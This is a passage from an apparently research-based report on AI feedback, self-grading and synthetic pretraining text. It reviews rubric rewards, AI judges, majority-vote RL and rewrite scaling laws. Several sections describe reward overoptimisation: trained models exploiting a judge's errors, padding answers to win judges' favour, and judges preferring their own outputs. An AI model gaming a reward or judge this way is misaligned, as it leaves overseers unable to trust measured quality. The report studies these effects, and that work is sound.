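where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.3/3.0, or 0.77. A checkable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can mark.

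Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used OpenAI models to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, using a small OpenAI model as judge. Results were best when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score, rather than when the scores for each item were combined in a weighted sum. Compared with direct scoring without a rubric, this method raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked against physician-written criteria, and by 7% on a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

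The same small model judged responses in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the 31% gain may come from learning to produce responses that this judge scores highly. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which don't have this problem.

A further experiment helps to show where the improvement came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

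| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge scores the answer directly | 23.9% |
| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| RL, human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A model wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' when it had a good answer to work from. Without one, the score fell by about four points. Humans now had to supply only one reference answer per prompt instead of rating every answer, and a stronger model could sometimes supply the reference too. Expert answers were also far more useful as a guide for grading than as examples to imitate.

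The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining checkable rewards for problems with definite answers with rubric rewards for open-ended questions has worked better than using either alone. Some researchers also use rubrics in mathematics, to penalise solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

The other change since 2022 is that judges reason in writing before they decide. The early results were mixed. Bai and colleagues found that reasoning helped larger models identify the better answer significantly more often, but it also made the judge's probabilities so extreme that they limited them to between 40% and 60%. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning raised agreement with human preferences by at most a point or two, and that averaging over 16 separate lines of reasoning lowered it from 78.0% to as little as 72.8%.

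Those were general-purpose models that had not been trained as judges. *RM-R1* (2025) describes judges that first learn from a stronger model's reasoning and then go through RL, with a reward that depends on a checkable outcome. For a chat prompt, the judge writes its own rubric before comparing the answers. For a mathematics or coding problem, it works out a solution first. These judges beat much larger reward models, and GPT-4o, by up to 4.9% on average across three benchmarks. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that judges trained this way also improve with more computing power, whether they reason for longer or make several attempts, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues saw with averaging.

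Judges of this kind still learn from people's preferences. *RRC* (2026) used HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 labelled comparisons in which people also explained their views of the answers. Its judges were trained on those explanations as examples of how to reason.

### What developers disclose

The Chinese developers of open models have published the most detail. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that judges its own work on tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. It compares its answers in pairs against several sets of rubrics. One set sets out the general values Moonshot wants the assistant to have, another is meant to block known ways of gaming the reward, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first used preference datasets to train the model as a judge. During RL, it kept updating the judge with results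 from tasks that have checkable answers, expecting the judge's accuracy on those tasks to carry over to subjective ones.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the company StepFun, describes a separate judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. StepFun uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the result into a probability of winning, which becomes the reward. The judge penalizes excessive length, and an answer with invented citations or overconfident claims gets no reward. For research reports, the judge marks each rubric item as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied.

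DeepSeek went furthest. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the conventional reward model with the model in training, which uses a rubric to reason about its own answers. DeepSeek also applies RL to the judging, so the model learns to answer and judge at the same time. The company says this needs only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations" and performs better than the older method.

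DeepSeek used this to train specialist models, then combined their skills in one final model by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and a teacher assigns a probability to every token in it. Lambert gives the score for each token as log π_T − log π, where π_T is the teacher's probability and π is the student's. The score is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did. This is also feedback from a model, and it is much more detailed than one reward for a whole answer, but it requires a teacher that is better at the task than the student.

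Anthropic, which invented RLAIF, still pays people to choose between answers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the company aimed post-training at the values in Claude's constitution, the much longer successor to the 16 principles. It also states that the company hires workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data used in RL as part of the model's training corpus. Neither document gives the ratio of human to AI labels.

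### Where labs still prefer human ratings

According to Lambert, academic papers mostly find that AI preference labels do as well as human ones, yet the leading labs treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. But labs have largely stopped paying people to write ordinary example answers, because models now write better ones.

His rule of thumb, which may explain part of this, is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If each human rater independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, a majority vote of five is right about 90% of the time, and adding more raters improves it further. But if a judge model consistently overrates confident prose, asking it five times doesn't remove that bias, and RL will push the model being trained towards such prose. Researchers have found several biases of this kind, including a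 tendency for judge models to prefer their own answers over those of other models.

The rule has exceptions because human raters also share biases. The old labels, for example, rewarded evasive refusals. Lambert reports that sending most comparisons to a model and the hardest ones to people worked best in later studies that included reasoning tasks, which fits the rule. NVIDIA mixes human preference data with model feedback in several of its published training methods. Lambert advises newcomers to begin with AI feedback and expect to add human feedback as a project grows.

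Labs may also want human ratings for finer control over a product's behavior or an assistant's personality, but Lambert notes that no one has studied this. Lee and colleagues thought that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, because an AI judge's biases could pass into the trained model and grow.

### What the method saves

The saving matters most in RL because it requires so many judgments. In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to every prompt, so one pass through 20,000 prompts required 320,000 judgments. At a dollar each, human ratings would have cost $320,000 per pass for a small research model, and the raters would have had to keep up with a model that changed after every batch. Without AI judges, labs could hardly do RL at this scale on tasks that a program can't check.

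However, these quantities are tiny compared with pretraining data. Constitutional AI used 318,127 comparisons. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens each, they come to about 320 million tokens, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 33 trillion used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The raters themselves add even less information, since each choice between two answers carries at most one bit and all the choices together would fit in 40 kilobytes.

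Replacing human raters with AI therefore barely reduces the shortage of training text. To relieve it, models would have to generate the text themselves or learn enough from RL that a lab needed less of it.

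## Can a model improve by grading its own work?

A model can improve by grading its own work if it judges answers better than it writes them. In published experiments the gains were often large, but most stopped after two or three rounds, and longer training sometimes reversed them. The most dependable remedy is evidence from outside the model.

### The objection from information theory

Let W stand for the facts about the world, X for a model's training text, and Y for text that the model then writes. Mutual information, I, measures how much one of these reveals about another. According to the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory,

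I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

One objection to self-grading is that a model's output can't contain more information about the world than its training text did, however the model processes that text. Random sampling doesn't add any, because random numbers carry no information about the world. The model's grades for its own answers also derive from the training text, so they can't add any either.

The theorem is correct, but it measures the information available to someone with unlimited computing power. The clues of a sudoku puzzle determine its solution, so by this measure the solution adds nothing to the clues. But finding the solution still takes work, and a model that trains on solved puzzles may learn things it wouldn't learn from the clues alone.

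Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners with limited computation. Among all programs that can run within a time limit, they look for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

- |P| is the length of the program in bits. For the best program, they call this length the epiplexity of the data X. It represents the structure that a learner with that much time can find.
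- The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of the program's predictions. It represents whatever still looks random to that learner.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models learned rule 15 quickly because it had little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose outcome looked random. They kept improving on rule 54 as they found more structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, but only rule 54 produced data with much to learn from. Finzi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which started with the rules of chess and no human games and became superhuman.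 They add that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

Computation also can't supply facts that nothing in the training data implies, such as yesterday's football results. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that the inequality applies only to closed systems, and a system is no longer closed once it receives an outside signal, such as the output of a program that checks answers. A model that grades itself without such help can still work out consequences of what it has read and make half-learned knowledge usable.

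### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly. It answers each question twice, and a judge picks one of the two answers. When exactly one is right, the judge picks it 80% of the time.

| The two answers | How often | Judge ends up with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | always |
| Exactly one right | 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% | 80% of the time |
| Both wrong | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | never |

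The chosen answers are right 9% + 0.8 × 42% = 42.6% of the time. A judge that picked at random would get 9% + 21% = 30%, which is no gain at all. In general, if the model is right with probability p and the judge finds the right answer with probability q, the gain is

2p(1 − p)(q − ½)

Training the model to imitate the chosen answers could then raise its own accuracy to about 42.6%. If the judge stayed 80% accurate, further rounds would raise the model's accuracy to 57%, 72% and 84%.

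Real models don't improve so smoothly. The example assumes that the model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly. If it instead always got the same 30% of questions right and the rest wrong, its two answers to a question would never differ in correctness, and even a perfect judge would be useless. The judge's task also gets harder as the model improves, because the remaining mistakes are subtler.

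*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers that pass the judge minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the example, the gap is 12.6 points. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides this gain by the room for improvement. In the example, the room for improvement is 70 points, so the relative gap is 12.6/70, or 18%.

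### Which models and tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models of up to 72 billion parameters, and had the same models or others judge them. On school mathematics, the smallest models could answer some questions but mostly gained nothing from checking their own answers. When the judge reasoned in writing and gave a score out of 10, the relative gain from checking grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. This somewhat supports the forecast that bigger labs will get more from self-grading, although the absolute gain showed no such trend.

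When the judge and the writer were varied separately, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger writer. A lab that doesn't already have the best model can therefore widen the gap by using a better one as the judge, but it is then partly distilling that model.

The gap also depends on the task. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen2 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from 9% correct to 26% by filtering its own answers. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't reason well enough even to check a finished grid. On trivia questions, a model that didn't know an answer usually couldn't recognise it either, and every model's gap was below one percentage point.

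In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did find a gap for facts that a model has only partly learned. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce it, and the gap mostly closed with enough repetition. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the old ones sooner than the ability to recognise them.

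The same thing happened with GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect score, it would pick the correct one about 84% of the time, if a coin toss decided whenever it accepted or rejected both. By the formula above, choosing between two of its own answers would raise its accuracy from 50% to 67%.

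That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores. A model's own wrong answers are the ones it rates most plausible, so it should reject them less reliably. This may also partly explain why Song and colleagues, who tested models on their own answers, found almost no gap on trivia.

Tasks such as creative writing have no agreed measure of correctness. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on such tasks by using rubrics to compare pairs of their answers. After training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters won 54.6% of comparisons with its original version, and one with 14 billion won 75.2%. The larger model's greater gain matches the results for mathematics, though a preference for one text over another is weaker evidence of improvement than a correct answer.

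### Self-rewarding models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment in repeated self-grading. Researchers at Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of five. The researchers paired the best answer with the worst and trained the model on these preferences without a separate reward model. They then repeated the process, using the improved model to write and score the answers.

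| | Human examples only | After one self-graded round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The most encouraging result is that the model became a better judge without any new examples of judging. But GPT-4 decided the win rates, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. The model's answers had more than doubled in length. The researchers also rated the later models higher when they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves. Mathematics scores fell slightly, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. They expected the gains to level off.

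Later experiments support this. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran a similar method for three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model's win rate was lower after the third round than after the first. The researchers had used the same prompts in every round and suggested that new ones might help. Song and colleagues repeated self-grading on school mathematics with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. Some of the smaller models' first-round gain came from learning to put the answer in the expected format.

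Song's team traced the stall to a loss of variety in the models' answers. After training, the models were more likely to be right on a single attempt, but when given many attempts at each question, they solved fewer questions overall. A likely reason is that the models had marked some rare correct answers wrong and so learned to stop giving them. But better grading wouldn't fix everything. In *EvoCoT* (2025), researchers gave models the correct answers and had them write the reasoning to train on. Most of the models still stopped improving after one or two rounds.

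Another possible cause is that the model's judging doesn't improve as fast as its answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had a model judge its own judgments as well as its answers and trained it on both. The win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on the benchmark Yuan's team used.

### Majority vote and confidence as rewards

For questions with short answers, a model can grade itself without a written judgment. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Attempts that matched it got a reward of 1, and the others got 0. They trained the model on each test's questions, without the answers.

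A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500 problem set. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. After training, a smaller model scored much higher on single attempts than it had by majority vote before training, so the accuracy of the initial votes did not limit how much it could improve.

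The method worked even when the vote was usually wrong. On AIME, the most common answer was initially correct for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them differed from the most common answer even when that was also wrong, so they correctly received no reward.

The gains were smaller on harder problems. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose by 45 points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and by 17 on the hardest. On the easiest problems, its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers could be at most 3,072 tokens long, so part of the gain probably came from finishing within the limit.

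He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a team that included several of the same researchers, explained why this can't continue indefinitely. If the most common answer makes up a share p of attempts, the best response to the reward is to raise that share to

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With β = 1, a share of 40% would become 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. When He and colleagues trained a small model on single problems, using its confidence as the reward, training changed whether its most likely answer was correct in only 3 of 25 cases. In the other 22 it made the model more certain of whatever it had preferred at the start.

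In a larger experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on about 17,000 problems with majority voting at first did as well as the same model trained with the correct answers. Then its accuracy collapsed, and even the most stable settings found delayed this only to about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems. Rewarding the model's confidence in various ways also led to collapse. One version rewarded the total probability of an answer, which is higher for short texts, so the answers became too brief. Others rewarded average certainty per token, and the model began repeating itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

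Training on 128 problems or fewer didn't cause collapse. In one test, the researchers chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model still improved on other competition problems, so correct answers can't explain the gain. Earlier work they cite attributes the early gains from such training to the model learning the expected output format.

Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. A small sample may miss the model's most common answer, which more attempts can correct. But that answer may itself be wrong, and in general no amount of sampling can reveal this. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the model checked its answers as well as voting on them, which improved single-attempt accuracy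 at every size tested, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

### Can self-grading reach harder problems?

Even if RL mostly shifts probability among answers that the model could already give, it can still make the model much more likely to get long answers right, because gains at each step multiply. If a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof in about one attempt in a thousand. If practice on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 90%, it succeeds in about one attempt in three.

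It is uncertain whether models can make that jump without outside help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters improved at puzzles with two or three people by training on its own feedback, but couldn't progress to puzzles with six to eight people without being given the correct answers. Smaller models often changed correct solutions into incorrect ones when they checked their work. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with correct answers.

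### When the score rises and quality falls

The collapse under majority voting is a case of reward overoptimisation. Any judge makes mistakes, so training for the highest scores also favours answers that the judge overrates. At first, most high-scoring answers really are better. Once the model has made most of the easy improvements, exploiting the judge's mistakes becomes the easiest way to score higher.

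Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the score from the large one rose, peaked and fell. In RL, the large model's score followed

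d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty above). Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline.

A lab can respond by stopping training early, if it has an independent measure of quality to determine when. It can also retrain the judge on the model's latest answers, so that the judge learns to mark down the tricks in them. Moonshot and DeepSeek both keep training the judge during RL. Retraining fixes the judge's known faults, but the model may then find new ones, and a judge that learns only from its own judgments may never detect them.

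### Judges that prefer their own style

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, and it favoured answers from its own model family by about the same amount. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias, and showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%.

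A model may rank its own answers highly because they are good, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to separate bias from real quality. A model might also prefer its own answers because it finds their phrasing easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on coding and medical tasks and found that some bias remained even among texts that were about equally predictable to the judge. The bias was stronger when the judge identified a text as its own.

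A model's bias toward its own writing doesn't distort self-grading if it adds the same bonus to every answer, because RL depends on the differences between the answers' scores. The bias does harm if the most typical answers get the largest bonus, because training will then make the model's writing more uniform. The judge may also share the writer's blind spots.

Judges from other model families can reduce both problems. Combining different kinds of check also helps. Song and colleagues found that three ways of questioning the largest Qwen2 model gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

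### Outside evidence and more thinking time

Outside evidence can correct mistakes that a model and its judge share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round under majority voting, and how checking answers with a tool can overturn it. Even a little evidence may be enough. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount they changed fell by 55%, and most of the changes were rephrasing. A single verification step in the third round got them making progress again.

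When answers are simple to check, a model can check its own work reliably enough to improve. He and colleagues trained models on puzzles where the goal is to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and had each model check its own answers. The checks became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, then recovered, while the number of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. A version that had already been trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% correct to over 80%.

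Letting the judge reason for longer has helped mainly with reasoning tasks. In Song and colleagues' mathematics experiments, judges that only labelled an answer correct or incorrect had almost no gap left after one round of training, while judges that reasoned first remained useful for two or three. But Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning made almost no difference to overall accuracy on facts. OpenAI's models accepted more of the correct statements and also more of the incorrect ones.

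## Can synthetic text replace human text in pretraining?

Synthetic text can make a limited supply of human text go further, but experiments so far give little reason to think it can replace human text. Models have learned most from mixtures of human documents and rewritten versions of them. Training only on rewrites has usually done no better than training only on human text, and training only on text that a model wrote without a source document has done worse. If each new model learns only from the previous model's output, quality falls with each generation.

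### Writing, rewriting and distillation

A model can write a document from only a topic or a few keywords. Microsoft made this approach well known with its Phi models, which it trained partly on generated textbook-style text. A model can also rewrite a human document, for example as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Most of the facts in a rewrite come from the original.

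Both kinds of text can involve distillation if the model that generates the text is stronger than the model being trained. A lab that already has the best model has no stronger model to distill from, so the experiments that matter most for the forecast are those in which the generating model was trained only on the same human text as the model being trained.

A model that rephrases existing text can't add new facts about the world, but it can state the same fact in several ways. Another model trained on those versions may learn a fact from the second or third that it didn't learn from the first.

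### A scaling law for rewrites

The most informative experiments so far are in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, which Nicholas Roberts, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton, Stanford and the trading firm Jane Street published in October 2026. They extended the Chinchilla formula to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

- N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. D counts human and rewritten tokens together.
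- R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites.
- T is the number of distinct human tokens available.
- E(R) replaces the constant E. It is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text in this mixture.
- F is a penalty for repeating human text.

The team measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. They measured it on Paloma, a collection of 16 text sources that includes Wikipedia, web pages, social media and computer code.

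The new floor has the form

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

An infinitely large model would learn to reproduce its training mixture exactly, so its remaining loss depends on how well the mixture covers the test text. The λₙ term accounts for test text that is more like the human documents, and it raises the loss as rewrites replace those documents. The λₛ term accounts for test text that is more like the rewrites, and it lowers the loss as the lab adds more of them. λₙ and λₛ reflect how much test text is of each kind. ρₙ is how common the first kind is among the rewrites compared with the human documents, and ρₛ is how common the second kind is among the human documents compared with the rewrites.

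The floor can be calculated from the published constants and set beside the losses of four large models that the team trained:

| Share of rewrites | Fitted floor, E(R) | Measured loss at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.806 | 1.061 |
| 10% | 0.730 | not tested |
| 32% | 0.723 | 0.983 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.988 |
| 100% | 0.790 | 1.052 |

By this formula, a 10% share of rewrites brings about 90% of the possible gain, and any share from 10% to 50% works nearly as well as the best one. The steep initial drop is uncertain, because the fitted value of ρₛ was the lowest the procedure allowed.

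The repetition penalty is

F = P(1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

The fraction (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over the human text. F is zero for up to one pass and grows with each additional pass. The factor (1 − R)^s makes repetition less harmful when rewrites make up more of the mixture. P and s are fitted constants.

### What rewriting costs

Roberts and colleagues also count the compute spent on the rewrites:

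C = 6ND + 4·N_r·R·D

N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. For each token of a rewrite, the rewriter performs about two operations per parameter to read the original and two more to write the new version. The formula assumes a rewrite is as long as its source and leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter.

The rewriter's share of the total is 4·N_r·R / (6N + 4·N_r·R), so it doesn't depend on the amount of text. For a model of 22 billion parameters, it works out as follows:

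| Rewriter | Share of rewrites | Share of compute spent on rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 32% | 1.6% |
| 22 billion parameters | 32% | 18% |
| 22 billion parameters | 100% | 40% |

Rewriting therefore takes little compute if a small model can do it. Even the most demanding case in the table less than doubles the compute needed for the training run. These figures are counts of operations, and hardware often runs less efficiently when generating text than when training on it, so the added cost in money could be proportionally higher.

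### Results with plenty of human text

In one set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues had more human text than they could use, from a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu. They rewrote the pages with SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model that its developers had trained on 11 trillion tokens, using about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The model turned each page into a mathematical exposition, a list of frequently asked questions, a table or a tutorial.

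The team fitted the formula to about 600 small models, then used it to predict the best mixture for much larger ones. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP because the rewriter stayed the same size, so rewriting took less compute relative to training. The benefit of rewrites didn't grow with scale in this formula, since E(R) is the same at every size. If rewriting took no compute, the best share under the formula would be about 33% at every budget.

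The four models in the table above tested the prediction. Each had 22 billion parameters and trained on 76 billion tokens. The 32% mixture did best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction, although its training run used 33 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

That model also predicted 10 of the 16 Paloma sources better than its rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. On average, the rewriter was slightly better, at 0.972 bits per byte against 0.983. Most of the 10 wins didn't depend on rewrites, since the model trained only on human text already beat the rewriter on six of those sources. The margins on the other four were at most 0.008 bits per byte. The rewriter had also been post-trained, which tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its base model beat the 22-billion-parameter model on 13 of the 16 sources.

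Much of the average gain looks like distillation. The loss on computer code fell from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for a third of the improvement across all 16 sources. FineWeb-Edu contains little code, but SmolLM2's training data included a lot. On two sources of ordinary web pages, the loss rose very slightly. However, across the 16 sources, the best share of rewrites was unrelated to how strong the rewriter was on each source, which is evidence against distillation.

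The lower loss didn't make the model noticeably better at answering questions. Its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests was 62.2%, compared with 61.9% for the model trained only on human text. Training entirely on rewrites reduced accuracy to 59.4%.

Rewriting also helped much less when the human text was better. Roberts and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with DCLM, a web collection that gives lower losses than FineWeb-Edu. The best share of rewrites fell to about 8%, and the estimated gain fell from 0.083 bits per byte on FineWeb-Edu to 0.006 on DCLM. A leading lab that has spent years improving its filters may see gains closer to those on DCLM, though the DCLM runs were small.

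### Results with scarce human text

The second set of experiments better matches the situation of a lab that has run out of human text and has no stronger model to help. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass over those tokens. They then used 4,000 examples from GLM-5.2, a far stronger model, to teach the rewriter to follow rewriting instructions. These examples totaled 7 million tokens, too few for much distillation.

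The models had 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and their compute budgets equaled 3 to 24 passes over the human text. With human text alone, the loss began to rise after about three passes. Adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best human-only run at every model size.

For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from 13% at the smallest compute budget to 71% at the largest. At the largest budget, the model made about five passes over the human text and also read 58 billion tokens of rewrites, nearly 12 times the length of the original. Generating the rewrites took about a third of the compute. The final loss was about 1.165 bits per byte. A model that used the whole budget to repeat the human text finished at 1.512, and its best checkpoint reached only 1.241.

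This is the best evidence so far that a model can gain from text written by a model no larger than itself. Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but for question answering the 3-billion-parameter model did better when trained on human text alone until its budget exceeded six passes. The smallest model did better with human text alone at all but one budget.

The rewriter's size mattered mainly when rewrites made up most of the training mixture. At 13% rewrites, a 1-billion-parameter model learned slightly more from a 550-million-parameter rewriter than from a 3-billion-parameter one, but the larger rewriter was clearly better when the mixture was all rewrites. When the team gave a rewriter SmolLM2's much fuller post-training, the loss of models trained on its text fell by another 0.046 on average, mostly on code and one mixed web source. Some of that gain probably came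 from knowledge in the outside post-training data.

The rewrites contained errors, but the team didn't count them. SmolLM2's version of a page about an African development programme, for example, added a founding date of 1999 that wasn't in the original. Other rewrites got arithmetic wrong or contradicted their source.

It isn't clear whether larger models would benefit in the same way. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* projected that paraphrasing a fixed body of text would stop helping above 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this, but that model had plenty of human text to train on, and its rewriter had been trained on other data. Their experiments with scarce text stopped at 3 billion parameters.

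### Rewrites compared with generated textbooks

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters to compare kinds of synthetic text. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages in clear prose or as questions and answers, and to write new textbook chapters based on keywords from the web.

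With large datasets, a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training as web text alone to reach the same loss. Rewrites alone were no better than web text, and textbooks alone were notably worse. In a finer search over about 400 models, the best share of rewrites was roughly 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller runs, though it rose with scale.

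The 30% figure is close to the 33% that Roberts and colleagues would recommend if rewrites were free, as Kang and colleagues treated them. The five- to tenfold speed-up is less likely to carry over to a leading lab. The human text in this comparison was unfiltered, so rewriting also cleaned it up, and a lab with well-filtered text already has some of the gain from cleaning.

Using a larger model to rewrite text stopped helping beyond a certain size. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model's text was more useful than the smallest model's, but the 70-billion-parameter model's was no better, and its clear-prose rewrites were worse. If the same holds when training larger models, a lab can avoid the compute-heavy cases in the cost table. If an 8-billion-parameter model produced 32% of the text for a model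 with 49 billion active parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rewriting would take a little over 3% of the compute.

### Training the rewriter

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, got more out of scarce human text by using RL to improve the model that rewrites it. They limited each model they pretrained to a tenth of the human text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. In their method, SynPro, a rewriter with about 1 billion parameters produced paraphrases and more structured versions of the text, such as questions with answers. They rewarded it for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source, and producing text that the model being pretrained had not yet learned. When that model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and had it rewrite the human text again.

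The experiment compared SynPro with repeating the human text until the model stopped improving, and with training on as many tokens of fresh human text as SynPro used in total. The scores are averages over nine multiple-choice tests.

| Model size | Human tokens | Repetition | SynPro | Fresh human text | SynPro's gain in effective text over repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 5.2× |
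| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 3.7× |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 3.4× |

The last column shows how much fresh human text, read once, would have given the same scores. That figure shrinks as the models grow, although the accuracy gain over repetition stays at about four points for the two larger models.

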